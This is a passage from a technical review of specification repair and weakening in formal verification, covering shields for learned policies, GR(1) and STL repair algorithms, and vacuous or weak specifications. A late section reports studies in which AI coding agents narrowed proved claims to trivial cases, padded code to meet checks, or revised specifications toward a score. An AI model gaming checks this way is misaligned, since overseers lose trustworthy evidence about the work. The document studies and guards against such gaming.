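In the 2025 paper, a synthesis tool builds a shield from the specification, and the shield supervises a learned policy. The shield permits every action that keeps the system inside the winning region, so the policy may, for example, pump early while electricity is cheap, even though no rule requires it. When a monitor detects a false assumption, the system pauses, the algorithm repairs the specification, and the synthesis tool builds a new shield.

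The researchers trained policies for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where methane and high water never coincided, then tested them for 20 episodes in a mine where they sometimes did. The reward was negative because it summed penalties for electricity use, pump switching and high water. Most policies used DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian train a policy to respect constraints but do not override its actions. The results for learned policies are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

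| Controller | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, shield for the original specification | −747 | 0% |
| DQN, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

Two other shields, each enforcing only one of the two guarantees, also had 0% success. The adaptive shield replaced 19% of the policy's actions. With this shield, the policy earned much more than the fixed controller for the repaired specification, which shows that leaving the policy some freedom is useful.

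The adaptive shield's 100% success rate refers to the repaired guarantees, not the original ones. No controller could have satisfied the original guarantees in an episode where methane and high water coincided, because they would have required the pump to be on and off at once.

The other controllers' failures are still informative. The shield for the original specification let the policy choose the action whenever the two guarantees conflicted, and the policy ran the pump while methane was present. Someone who had never seen the repaired specification would also call this a failure.

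The success rate doesn't measure flooding. A controller can satisfy the repaired guarantees while the water rises throughout a long spell of methane. The reward counts high water but combines it with the cost of electricity and switching, so we can't tell from it how often the mine flooded.

The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater. In the test, the submarine began using two units per step once its supply had fallen to 48 of 64 units. The repair deleted the false assumption and kept the guarantee that the oxygen never runs out. It also deleted two of the four recurring goals, which were to rescue divers at the two deepest levels.

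These goals were at risk because a full tank, used at two units per step, lasts only 32 steps. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so a return trip to the third level, at depth 68, takes 34 steps, and one to the fourth, at depth 92, takes 46.

After training for 10 million steps with five random seeds, the policy with the adaptive shield never ran out of oxygen in the test. Policies with no shield, a hand-written shield or the original shield almost always did. However, the experiment measured success only by the oxygen guarantee, so a submarine that never left the surface would also have scored 100%. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also scored 100%, but their policies were so cautious that they earned rewards of only 20 and 22.

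The adaptive shield's policy earned 59, with a standard error of 20, so it probably did better than these two. A shield built before the test from the repaired specification earned 76, with a standard error of 14, which is too close to 59 to show that either is better.

A specification is realisable if the system can win from the start of the game. Realisability therefore doesn't guarantee that the system's current state lies inside the new winning region after a repair, although Georgescu and colleagues also conclude that it always does. In Seaquest the current state was still inside the region because the change came early enough. A submarine that dives straight down is at depth 64 when it has 48 units left, and it needs 32 to return at the faster rate.

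If the faster rate had started when 24 units remained, a submarine at depth 92 would have needed 46 units to return. The original shield would have let it stay there, since 23 units were enough at the old rate. In that case, repairing the specification would have protected only later dives.

### Three repairs for a locked bus

Buckworth and colleagues' algorithm stops at the first realisable repair it finds. In their 2026 paper, Georgescu and colleagues search more widely. Their algorithm can weaken a formula in three ways:

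- It adds a condition, so that "after high water, pump" becomes "after high water without methane, pump".
- It adds an alternative, so that "p must be true" becomes "p or q must be true".
- It allows a delay, so that "always p" becomes "always eventually p".

It explores combinations of these changes, starting with the smallest. It then applies the preference for strong guarantees and strong assumptions, and merges the remaining repairs into one if it can.

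The paper's main example is an arbiter, which controls two devices' access to a shared bus. It must eventually grant every request, never give both devices access at once, and never give access while the bus is locked. A third party, such as a user, controls the lock. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked, but a trace shows it locked at the first step. The paper discusses three replacements for this assumption.

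| Repaired assumption | Guarantees given up | Is it true of the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| None: the old assumption is deleted | "No access while the bus is locked" | There is nothing that could be false, but the arbiter now ignores the lock |
| Whenever a device has access, the bus is unlocked | None, according to the paper | It describes the arbiter's duty, not the user's behaviour |
| The bus is unlocked again and again | None | It depends on whether the user always unlocks the bus in the end |

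The 2023 algorithm produces the first. It contains no false claim about the user, but it omits a guarantee that the arbiter could have kept.

The second restates the guarantee "no access while the bus is locked" as an assumption. Suppose the user locks the bus permanently while a device is waiting. If the arbiter never grants access, the assumption holds and the device waits forever, which violates a guarantee. If the arbiter grants access, it violates the guarantee about the lock and makes the assumption false in the same step. The specification is therefore realisable only if the arbiter can make the assumption false instead of meeting its guarantees.

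The third assumption is a real claim about the environment. The arbiter can wait for the bus to be unlocked and then serve the devices in turn. Engineers can ask the people who control the lock whether they ever leave it on permanently. They can also add a time limit if they want a monitor to be able to detect when the assumption is violated.

The algorithm's final repair includes the third assumption but adds another, that the bus is locked only when neither device is requesting or using it. This happened to be true in the single step that the trace records. But a user can lock the bus while a device is waiting, and the arbiter's guarantees then no longer apply. The extra assumption is also unnecessary, because the third one alone makes the specification realisable.

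### Repairs that win the game but describe nothing

Georgescu and colleagues tested the algorithm on five specifications: the arbiter, a lift, the mine pump and two sets of traffic lights. They compared it with a simple method that deletes the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible. The learned repair was better by their preference rules in all five cases.

The learned repair had a clear practical advantage over the simple method for one set of traffic lights. The specification assumed that a car at a green light is gone by the next step, but in the trace a car stayed where it was while police were present. The simple method gave up the guarantee that the road repeatedly becomes clear. The learned repair kept that guarantee by assuming that cars leave at once if there are no police and leave eventually in any case. Both assumptions are plausible, although one trace cannot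 show that the police caused the delay.

The lift's specification assumed that its three buttons are never all on at the same time. In the trace, all three are on while the lift is on the first floor. The simple method deletes the assumption, and the lift can still meet every guarantee. The learned repair assumes that all three buttons can be on only while the lift is on the first floor. The preference rules favour this repair because its assumptions are stronger, but it will soon fail when passengers turn on all three buttons while the lift is on another floor.

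The learned repair for the mine pump is dangerous. The paper presents it as better than both of the simple method's solutions, says that stakeholders no longer need to choose between them, and lists the learned guarantees as equivalent to the original ones. But the specification in its appendix keeps the rule "after high water, the pump is on" and loosens the methane rule. After methane, the pump must now be off in the next step *unless methane and high water are both present in that step*. The repair also adds an assumption that the two never occur together while the pump is running.

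Suppose methane and high water appear together. The system has two options:

- It leaves the pump off. In the next step the pump has to be on, because the water was high. The environment now clears the methane, so the exception no longer applies and the pump also has to be off. The system loses.
- It switches the pump on at once. Methane and high water are now present while the pump is running, which contradicts the new assumption. The environment has broken a rule, so the system wins.

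A controller built from this specification therefore has to start the pump when methane is present. Similarly, if the example car's specification assumed that nobody steps into the road while the car is accelerating, the controller could accelerate towards pedestrians to make that assumption false.

The trick works because the new assumption mentions the pump, which the system controls. Alur and colleagues' basic method avoids this problem by using only the environment's variables in assumptions. Engineers can't always do that, since "two steps of pumping bring the water down" is a fact about mines that mentions the pump. But when an assumption mentions something the system controls, they should check whether the system can win by making the assumption false.

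### The cost of the search

Synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For GR(1), the time is polynomial in the number of states in the game, but this number doubles with every added yes-or-no variable. The mine pump has 3 variables and 8 states. A specification with 37 variables has about 10¹¹ possible states, and one with 79 has about 6 × 10²³. Tools handle this many states by representing whole sets of them as formulas, but this doesn't always work.

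A repair algorithm has to repeat the realisability check for every candidate. The 2026 algorithm examined 831 specifications for the arbiter and 4,571 for the mine pump, of which 3,762 were realisable. Its search always ends, because *n* variables allow only 2^(2^*n*) different conditions on a single step. The mine pump's three variables allow 256 conditions, but the arbiter's five allow more than four billion.

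Georgescu and colleagues write that their algorithm is too slow for repairs during operation. They suggest using it beforehand, by predicting which assumptions may fail and preparing a specification for each case. This would help only with violations that someone predicted, such as the wet road in the car example, since engineers know that it will rain. Preparing repairs in advance would also give people time to notice that a repaired controller starts the pump when methane is present.

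### Language models as a source of repairs

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to speed up the search. It leaves the guarantees unchanged and prompts the model for new skills that would let a robot satisfy them. In one example, a robot moves a cup between two tables and must never bring an empty cup into a certain area. The specification assumes that the cup can only become empty while it is on a table. When the cup becomes empty in the robot's hand on the way to that area, the robot has no suitable action. The model suggests adding a skill for turning round and carrying the cup back.

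The system first has the language model describe the robot's surroundings and its existing controller in ordinary language. The model then proposes skills in a fixed format. A formal tool relaxes the violated assumption so that it allows the observed event, adds the new skills, and checks whether the specification is realisable. If it isn't, the system uses the counterstrategy to tell the model which rule a skill breaks or which goal is still unreachable. The model may try up to five times.

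Meng and colleagues tested their method on 12 violations in four simulated settings, with three runs each, and 35 of the 36 runs succeeded. Without the feedback, the success rate fell from 97% to 72%, and without the plain-language descriptions it fell to 56%. In the smallest of the object-handling settings, with 37 variables, a repair took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for an earlier, purely formal method. In the three larger settings, with 64 to 79 variables, the formal method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. The researchers let it continue on one of these violations, and it ran out of memory after more than five hours. They used OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, so current models may well do better.

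In this set-up, the language model cannot change the guarantees, and a formal tool checks every proposal. But each new skill also adds an assumption about the world, such as that the robot can turn in place and carry the cup back without hitting anything. The realisability check does not test this assumption. If the robot's arm is too wide for the passage, the specification is still realisable, but the robot will get stuck.

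## Relaxing numerical limits within set bounds

A repair algorithm that rewrites formulas can produce a rule nobody intended, such as the one that starts the mine pump when methane is present. Often a smaller change is enough. An STL formula contains thresholds, such as 10 m, and time windows, such as "within 5 s". Engineers can loosen a guarantee by changing only one of these numbers. The revised formula is easy to read, but almost any system will satisfy it if the numbers change enough, so designers also have to decide how much change to allow.

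### Thresholds and time windows

Suppose a drone must always keep at least 10 m away from other drones, and on one flight its closest approach is 8.5 m. The robustness value is 8.5 − 10 = −1.5. If the operators relax the limit to 8 m, the value for the same flight becomes 8.5 − 8 = +0.5.

Thresholds can also appear in a condition. Lowering the threshold in "If the battery is below 40%, land" to 20% weakens the rule, because the drone then has to land in fewer situations.

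For time windows, the direction depends on the operator. Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, give an example of each kind:

- A lift must *eventually* arrive, within 30 s of a call. If its main motor fails, a backup motor may only manage 60 s. The longer window makes the guarantee weaker, since a lift that arrives within 30 s also arrives within 60.
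- A medical ventilator must *always* be on for 120 minutes after a power failure. A longer window would make this guarantee stronger, because the ventilator would have to run for longer. Relaxing it means shortening the window, for instance to 90 minutes.

Andrew and colleagues prove that making the window in "p until q" end later always weakens the formula. A longer window permits a later q but does not require one, so every trace that satisfied the old formula also satisfies the new one. Chu and colleagues do not allow changes to the window. They argue that a longer one lets q come later but, incorrectly, that it also requires p to hold for longer.

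### How far a degraded system falls short

Andrew and colleagues' algorithm searches for the smallest change to a formula's time window that makes the formula true of a given system. A verification tool supplies a counterexample, and the algorithm changes the window just enough that the counterexample no longer violates the formula. It repeats these steps until the formula holds or no window can make it hold.

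The researchers tried the algorithm on a model of a robot that leaves its home, collects food and should return within 3 time steps. The algorithm reported that no window was long enough, because they had left the battery out of the model and the robot could search forever. After they added the battery, the algorithm found that the robot always returned within 20 steps. Of 419 real requirements from eight sets, about 30% had a time window that the algorithm could relax.

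The algorithm has no maximum, so its result shows what the system can do, not whether that is acceptable. The ventilator's 120-minute requirement comes from a regulation, and Andrew and colleagues want to know exactly how far a degraded ventilator falls short. A hospital can use the 90-minute figure to plan for backup power, but the ventilator still violates the regulation.

### Finding and loosening conflicting limits

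Sometimes a system could meet each limit separately but not all of them together. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed a method for controllers that plan a short time ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Each plan is the solution to an optimisation problem. Its constraints come from the physics of the system and from the STL formulas. If no plan meets all the constraints, the method repairs the formulas as follows:

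1. The solver finds a set of constraints that conflict, but would no longer conflict if any one of them were absent.
2. The tool traces these constraints back to thresholds in the STL formulas.
3. It adds a slack variable *s* ≥ 0 to each of them, so that "distance ≥ 10" becomes "distance ≥ 10 − *s*". The physics gets no slack.
4. It looks for the plan with the least total slack. If there is still no plan, it returns to step 1 to find more conflicting constraints.
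5. It relaxes each threshold by the largest slack that the plan needed at any moment.

Designers can also give each slack variable a weight, which makes some limits more expensive to relax than others.

The method finds a repair with the least slack, but this may not be the repair people want. In one example, two cars start from rest, each 1 m from the centre of a crossing, and approach it at right angles. They must never both be inside a 1 m square around the centre. The controlled car must also accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², and no plan satisfies both rules.

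The repair with the least slack shrinks the square by 0.26 m on one side and 0.07 m on another. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars will not collide and that the original requirement was too demanding. But one second after the start, the other car is at the centre of the crossing and the controlled car is 25 cm away. The cars avoid a collision only because the model treats them as points.

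The alternative is to keep the square and lower the minimum acceleration to 0.68 m/s², so that the controlled car lets the other car pass. This is safer, but its slack of 0.82 is larger than 0.33 (0.26 + 0.07), so the tool doesn't select it unless a designer intervenes.

A second example shows how much depends on the weights and on the kind of repair. If a rival car's starting speed is at least 0.5 m/s, the controlled car must always drive at 0.5 m/s or more. The rival starts at 0.55 m/s and the controlled car starts from rest, so it breaks the rule immediately. Ghosh and colleagues give three repairs:

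| What changes | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption | The rival starts at more than 0.56 m/s | The assumption is false, so the controlled car may do anything |
| The guarantee's threshold | Speed is always at least −0.01 m/s | A parked car satisfies it |
| The guarantee's time window | Speed is at least 0.5 m/s from 0.6 s onwards | The car has time to accelerate |

The tool chooses the first repair if the guarantee has the higher weight, and the second if the assumption does. The second repair is so weak because step 5 takes the shortfall at the start, when the car is standing still, and applies it to the whole race. Only the third repair preserves the rule's purpose. The first repair is vacuous in this race, although the paper says that its method rules out vacuous repairs.

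The method also sets no maximum on how far a limit can be relaxed. In a third example, a car is waiting in the middle of a junction to turn left when the light turns red. The researchers do not let the tool change the traffic-light rule, so it raises the car's speed limit from 1 to 2.42 and its acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9. If the original acceleration limit reflected what the engine or tyres could physically do, no real car could carry out the resulting manoeuvre.

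Repairs to time limits can have the same problem. When an aircraft generator fails, essential equipment must have power again within 100 ms. Each switch can take up to 80 ms, and one switch has to open before another may close, so the power can be off for 160 ms. The tool suggests either accepting 160 ms or assuming that the switches take at most 40 ms. The second repair is only valid if the aircraft has faster switches.

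### Setting the maximum in advance

The idea of marking some requirements as relaxable and others as fixed comes from an earlier language, RELAX (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010). RELAX keeps the ordinary "shall" for fixed requirements and adds phrases such as "as early as possible" for the rest. For instance, a requirement that an office system synchronise someone's devices every 30 minutes can be relaxed to "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. In an example of a smart home for a 65-year-old woman, the paper treats a minimum intake of liquid as critical to her life. If the sensors in her cups fail, the system has to meet this requirement in some other way.

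RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. "As early as possible" is completely true if the event happens immediately. It becomes less true the longer the event is delayed but never completely false, so the phrase sets no maximum delay.

In weakSTL, Chu and colleagues' extension of STL, designers set in advance the maximum amount by which each threshold and time window can be relaxed. If a requirement of "at least 10 m" can be lowered by up to 8 m, the weakest permitted version is "at least 2 m". While the system runs, an optimiser predicts the next few steps and chooses the system's actions and the relaxations together. It minimises the total amount by which the relaxations raise the robustness values. Relaxations are whole numbers, so if a drone can get no further away than 8.5 m, the optimiser has to relax the 10 m limit to 8 m.

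Its purpose is to resolve conflicts between features, which are separately developed functions that control the same machine. The usual solution is a fixed priority, where the system obeys one feature and ignores the other. Chu and colleagues compared the two approaches on two simulated drones:

| Drone | Requirement | Original limit | Weakest permitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ delivery | Fly fast enough to arrive on time | Delivery time | Same |
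| Organ delivery | Land if the battery is below the limit | 40% | 20% |
| Surveillance | Stay away from a pursuing drone | 10 m | 2 m |
| Surveillance | When near the edge of the map, move further away within 1 s | 20 m | 2 m |

The evaluation used 25 random scenarios for each drone and scored every run by its robustness against the original requirements, so relaxing the limits could not by itself raise a score. Averaged over both features, relaxation scored higher than a fixed priority in both case studies. For the organ delivery drone, both methods had negative averages, because the drone cannot land and fly on at the same time. Under a fixed priority, the feature with priority usually did best on its own requirement, while the other feature's requirement was violated by a large margin.

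The researchers also expected relaxation to protect the weakest permitted limits more reliably, but the results did not support this. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid crossing the boundary. The optimiser then had no solution, and the system carried out one of the two conflicting commands. The worst robustness value for the boundary rule was −22.26 with relaxation, which corresponds to about 2 m beyond the boundary, and −46.26 with a fixed priority, or about 26 m beyond.

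A preset maximum limits how far the optimiser can lower the requirement, but cannot ensure that the drone meets even the lowest version. Chu and colleagues recommend a fixed priority for very critical functions such as emergency braking.

Drift can also make the maximum unsafe. The example car needs 23.6 m to stop on a dry road, so its engineers could let the braking threshold fall from 25 m to 24 m. On the wet road, where it needs 35.6 m, every threshold in that range leads to a collision. Engineers have to recalculate the permitted range whenever an assumption behind it changes.

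### Comparing metres with seconds

To choose the smallest relaxation, an optimiser needs a way to compare a metre with a second. WeakSTL uses the change in the robustness value for both, but this can give strange results. Take the drone that must stay above 5 m for two seconds and flies at 6, 3 and 5.5 m at seconds 0, 1 and 2. Its robustness value is −2, and two different relaxations raise it to +1:

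- The operators lower the limit to 2 m.
- They keep the limit of 5 m but shorten the window to second 0 alone.

Both changes count as a weakening of 3, but the first still forbids the drone from flying below 2 m, while the second allows it to crash after the first instant. The measure also depends on the flight, so if the drone had stayed at 6 m throughout, shortening the window would have counted as no weakening.

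Weights make the trade-off explicit, for example by counting one second as much as two metres. But as the race shows, it is hard to predict which repair a set of weights will produce. People may find it easier to assign penalties to outcomes. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user sets a penalty of 5 for getting the bread from a bakery instead, 7 for getting the ice cream from the nearest shop, and 12 for coming back without ice cream.

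Using the same unit for every limit still does not determine how much to relax each one. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) describes a method that gives slack only to negotiable formulas, and notes that there are generally several ways to divide the smallest total slack among them. If a drone has to reduce its distances from two neighbours by a total of 3 m, it can take all 3 m from one or 1.5 m from each.

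Spreading the slack across all requirements can leave every one of them slightly violated. In a simulation in *Feasibility-aware Hybrid Control for Motion Planning under Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), relaxing all the constraints at once left only one of the original conditions satisfied. The paper's method instead selects which constraints to enforce, so that the system meets at least some of them in full.

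Another option is to rank the requirements, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). A lexicographic planner first makes the violation of the most important requirement as small as possible. It uses the next requirement only to choose between plans that are equally good on the first. Ranking needs no exchange rate, but the planner will accept any delay to gain a centimetre of distance. That is reasonable when the centimetre prevents a collision, but not when the drone is already far from any obstacle.

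Someone still has to set the weights, penalties or ranks. Ghosh and colleagues leave this to the designer, while Whittle and colleagues want the system's stakeholders, with an engineer's help, to decide which requirements are fixed. For a car, it matters a great deal who decides, because passengers benefit from arriving on time while pedestrians bear much of the risk of late braking.

### How a temporary relaxation ends

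Many relaxations are meant to be temporary. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, treat recovery as the reverse of relaxation. Designers specify an optimal and a minimal version of each requirement, and the system moves between them. For example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain visual contact within 5 s under the optimal version and within 15 s under the minimal one. Its required thrust may similarly fall from 100 to 50 newtons.

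When the vehicle detects a problem, such as murky water, an optimiser relaxes the requirement as little as possible. When the vehicle detects that the water has cleared, the optimiser tightens the requirement as much as possible. Ideally, the vehicle would keep checking whether it could meet a stricter requirement whatever the environment did, but this would take too much computing time.

In 100 random simulations, the vehicle inspected an average of 86 m of pipeline, compared with 50 m for an existing method that uses fixed responses, but the vehicle's results varied more. Because the minimal version is fixed, a series of small relaxations cannot add up to more than the designers allowed.

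However, nothing limits how long a relaxation lasts. The 15 s limit can remain in force indefinitely if the water stays murky or the vehicle fails to detect that it has cleared. This is a serious gap for a system exposed to drift, because the old conditions may never return, and the temporary relaxation would then become a permanent revision that nobody has approved.

RELAX has a similar weakness. Its relaxed rule for the office requires as many devices as possible to share the same data at all times, and all of them to do so eventually. Because the second part has no deadline, no finite trace can show that the system has broken it.

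Engineers can close this gap by adding a time limit to the relaxation. For the drone that may come as close as 8 m to others, they could add the rule "whenever the distance is below 10 m, it is at least 10 m again within 60 s". This is an ordinary STL formula that a monitor can check. The drone also needs a safe response, such as landing, if it is still closer than 10 m after 60 s. If its operators want it to keep flying at 8 m, they have to propose 8 m as the new permanent limit and justify it.

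## When weakening a requirement only makes the system pass

If the drone's operators permanently lower the limit from 10 m to 8 m, a drone that used to fail the check will pass without having improved. The new limit may still be right, for instance if 10 m was needlessly cautious. But passing the check isn't evidence that 8 m is right, because the operators chose the limit so that the drone would pass.

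### The argument

The worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who have to get a system past a check can improve the system or weaken the check.
2. Weakening the check is often cheaper.
3. Verification compares the system with its specification. It does not establish that the specification is worth satisfying.
4. So unless something else protects the specification, the pressure to pass will tend to weaken it.

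The first premise holds only if the same people control both the system and the check. A hospital cannot edit the regulation that requires its ventilators to run for 120 minutes. Inside a company, it is harder to keep control of the system and the check separate. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes locking the specification files while an AI agent works on a proof. This helps, but a team can still change an assumption or a definition in another file while the guarantee stays locked. After drift, the company may also have a good reason to unlock the files.

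A third way to pass is to meet the letter of a check that was weak from the start. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a course that required students to write a certain number of lines of code. Padding a program by hand takes effort, but an AI agent can do it with one prompt, and the padded program still passes its own tests.

The second premise is usually true in the short run. When the example car's computer overheats, raising the braking-delay limit from 0.5 to 0.9 s takes a few keystrokes, whereas a bigger fan has to go into every car. The saving disappears if the cars start hitting people, but much of the harm falls on pedestrians.

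The third premise is the strongest. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Their test collection includes 182 faulty pairs of a requirement and a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 pass verification, but they were chosen because they pass, so the result shows that such faults can pass but not how often they occur.

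Specifications that are too strict tend to get corrected, because correct code fails verification and somebody investigates. Nothing fails when a specification is too lenient, so those mistakes tend to accumulate even if nobody intends to cheat.

### Five forms of weakening

| Form | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | p and q | p | "Brake, and keep braking until stopped" becomes "brake" |
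| Narrowing the trigger | always (p → q) | always ((p and r) → q) | The braking rule applies only in daylight |
| Adding a convenient assumption | A → G | (A and B) → G | "The road is always dry" |
| Widening a window | q within 0.5 s | q within 0.9 s | The brakes may come on 0.4 s later |
| Redefining a term | always (p → q) | always (p → q), where p has a new meaning | "Obstacle" now means an object the detector reports with 95% confidence |

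Widening the window is the easiest weakening to notice because a number changes. With a delay of 0.9 s, the car can no longer stop within 25 m.

A narrower trigger can leave out the cases that matter. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, asked AI agents to write and prove claims about small programs. One program adds up numbers in a loop that runs *N* times. Some agents proved their claim only for *N* ≤ 0, where the loop does nothing. The proof was correct, and only a separate list of required inputs exposed the gap. Extra written guidance stopped an agent from narrowing its claim on one program, but on another, the agent with the guidance narrowed its claim while the agents without it did not.

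Adding an assumption to a specification can excuse much more than narrowing when a rule applies, though the two changes look similar. If the braking rule applies only on dry roads, the car may brake late on a wet stretch but must still brake on time everywhere else. If the specification instead assumes that the road is always dry, one wet stretch makes that assumption false, and the car then satisfies the whole specification no matter what it does on the dry stretches.

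Redefinition is the hardest to spot because the formula stays the same. Zhai and colleagues found a specification for splitting text into words whose definition of white space covered four of the 29 characters that Python treats as white space. This was probably an honest mistake. The effect of redefining a term depends on where it occurs in the formula. A narrower meaning of "obstacle" weakens the braking rule, and so does a broader meaning of "brake", such as any pressure on the pedal.

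### Vacuous satisfaction

A system satisfies a formula vacuously if part of the formula does not affect the result. The standard example is "always (request → eventually grant)", which is true of any system that never receives a request.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures this for learned policies. In one task, a policy must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". Two eight-move routes reach the goal. One crosses "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward.

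To tell them apart, Bacchiani makes the formula stricter by treating "reset" as impossible. The clause then becomes "never step on act". The second route still satisfies the formula, so the duty to reset made no difference there. The first route now violates it, so the duty did matter. The *vacuity score* of a clause is the share of successful traces on which it made no difference:

*V* = 1 − P(the clause mattered | the trace satisfies the formula)

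Suppose the example car makes 1,000 trips and obeys "always (near → brake)" on all of them, but an obstacle comes within 25 m on only 20. If braking were impossible, the formula would become "never near", which the other 980 trips satisfy, so the score is 0.98. Only 20 of the 1,000 trips give the company evidence about braking.

A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a car that keeps well away from obstacles is safer than one that often has to brake for them. But the company doesn't know how the car behaves when the trigger occurs, and drift, such as roadworks narrowing the streets, can make the trigger common. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger to occur.

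The training method also affects the vacuity score. Policies rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the whole formula, had vacuity scores on average 0.24 higher than equally successful policies. Policies that were also rewarded for progress towards satisfying it had scores 0.17 lower.

Bacchiani proves that engineers cannot always tell whether a clause matters by weakening it, retraining the policy and looking for a difference. If a policy always satisfies the stronger formula, it also always satisfies the weaker one and earns the maximum reward under both, so training with either formula may produce it. If the two runs produce different policies, the difference may be due to chance. So if a company drops "keep braking until stopped" and the retrained car still brakes to a stop, the company cannot conclude that the clause was unnecessary, because the next training run may produce a different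 policy.

### How a method can pass by deleting

*VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) tested how well different tools write specifications for existing Java code. One of the tools, Houdini, dates from 2001. It fills in templates to produce a large set of candidate statements about a program, then runs a verifier on them and deletes those the verifier refutes. It repeats the check and deletion until the verifier accepts every remaining statement.

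| Method | Accepted, 120 shorter tasks | Accepted, larger benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 104 (87%) | 359 of 662 (54%) |
| Best language-model prompting | 80 (67%) | 238 of 662 (36%) |
| Daikon, which generalises from observed runs | 22 (18%) | 87 of 662 (13%) |

Misu and colleagues then tested what the accepted specifications required. They took inputs with known correct outputs and altered the outputs, for instance by changing a number or deleting a list item. A good specification accepts the correct outputs and rejects the altered ones. They called a specification "meaningfully verified" if it did each at least half the time, which is a low bar.

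On the shorter tasks, Houdini's rate fell from 86% to 2%, so about 98% of the specifications it got past the verifier were badly incorrect or incomplete. On the larger benchmark, its rate fell from 54% to 0%. The rate for SpecGen, the prompting method that had done best on the shorter tasks, fell from 54% to 24%, so more than half of its accepted specifications failed too. No language model reached 11% on the larger benchmark with any prompting method.

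In one example of this failure, a language model wrote a specification for a program that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The specification requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turns "a" into "Q" would pass. It also excludes digits, which the program handles correctly.

Houdini keeps any statement that passes, and weak statements pass more easily. It was built to help annotate code, where small true facts can be useful, but its results show that the pass rate can be a misleading measure of quality. A company that deletes every clause that fails a check is following the same procedure manually, and will end up with the trivial specification "true", which every system satisfies.

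Misu and colleagues also built an agent that receives its score on these tests and revises the specification until the score is high enough. Its share of meaningful specifications was 5 percentage points higher than that of the best prompts on the shorter tasks and 12 points higher on the larger benchmark. Because the researchers judge the agent by the same measure it uses to revise, some of the gain may not carry over to other measures of quality.

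### Checks for weak specifications

Vacuity checks test whether a rule's trigger can occur. One of the tools in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) runs this check whenever a requirement passes, and reports a vacuous result if no state of the model satisfies the trigger. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), such checks are now standard in commercial verification tools, but nothing similar exists for the hand-written tests that people use to judge the work of AI agents. The checks usually need only modest computation, although *LASA* (2025) notes that for some logics the problem becomes co-NP-complete when the suspect part of a formula occurs more than once, so there is probably no fast general method.

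A vacuity check catches a trigger that never occurs, but not one that is too narrow. "An obstacle is within 25 m in daylight" does occur, so a rule with that trigger passes the check. The check can also miss properties that are true by definition. In the March 2026 newsletter *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Hillel Wayne examines an AI-written specification that allows a system to import data if the data are signed or the policy accepts unsigned data. The property it then checks, that the system refuses data when neither condition holds, only restates this definition.

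**Mutation tests** change the system and check whether it still meets the specification. If the changed system behaves differently and still passes, the specification allows both behaviours. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 real Dafny programs. A manual review of some of the undetected changes found five weak specifications.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, make the idea precise. For an input *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the specification allows. The specification is:

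- *strong* if *A*(*x*) contains exactly one output for every permitted input;
- *weak* if it contains more than one for some permitted input;
- *vacuous* if there are no permitted inputs.

One program in the data calculates how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also passes verification. This second program and the ladder example together prove that the specification is weak, which anyone can check by running both programs on that example.

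Of 3,910 verified programs, 3,323 had weak specifications. Most came from a benchmark that deliberately includes weak ones, so the proportion is a poor guide to ordinary practice. A smaller benchmark is more informative because people had labelled its specifications by hand, and Silva and colleagues proved that 19 of those labelled strong were weak.

Weak specifications also occur in serious systems. Silva and colleagues recount how earlier researchers found that the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require it to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. When those researchers removed the code that filters out repeated requests, the faulty system still passed verification.

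In a mutation test, a changed program may pass because it behaves the same as the original, so someone has to find an input on which the two differ to show that the specification is weak. If a search finds no changed program that passes but behaves differently, the specification may still be weak. Silva and colleagues' automated search missed 268 of the 3,323 weak specifications.

**Completeness checks** try to prove that a specification allows only one output for each input. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to check that any output the specification allows is the output the code produces. For a program that returns the larger of *a* and *b*, the specification "the result is at least *a*" fails because it allows results that the code never returns.

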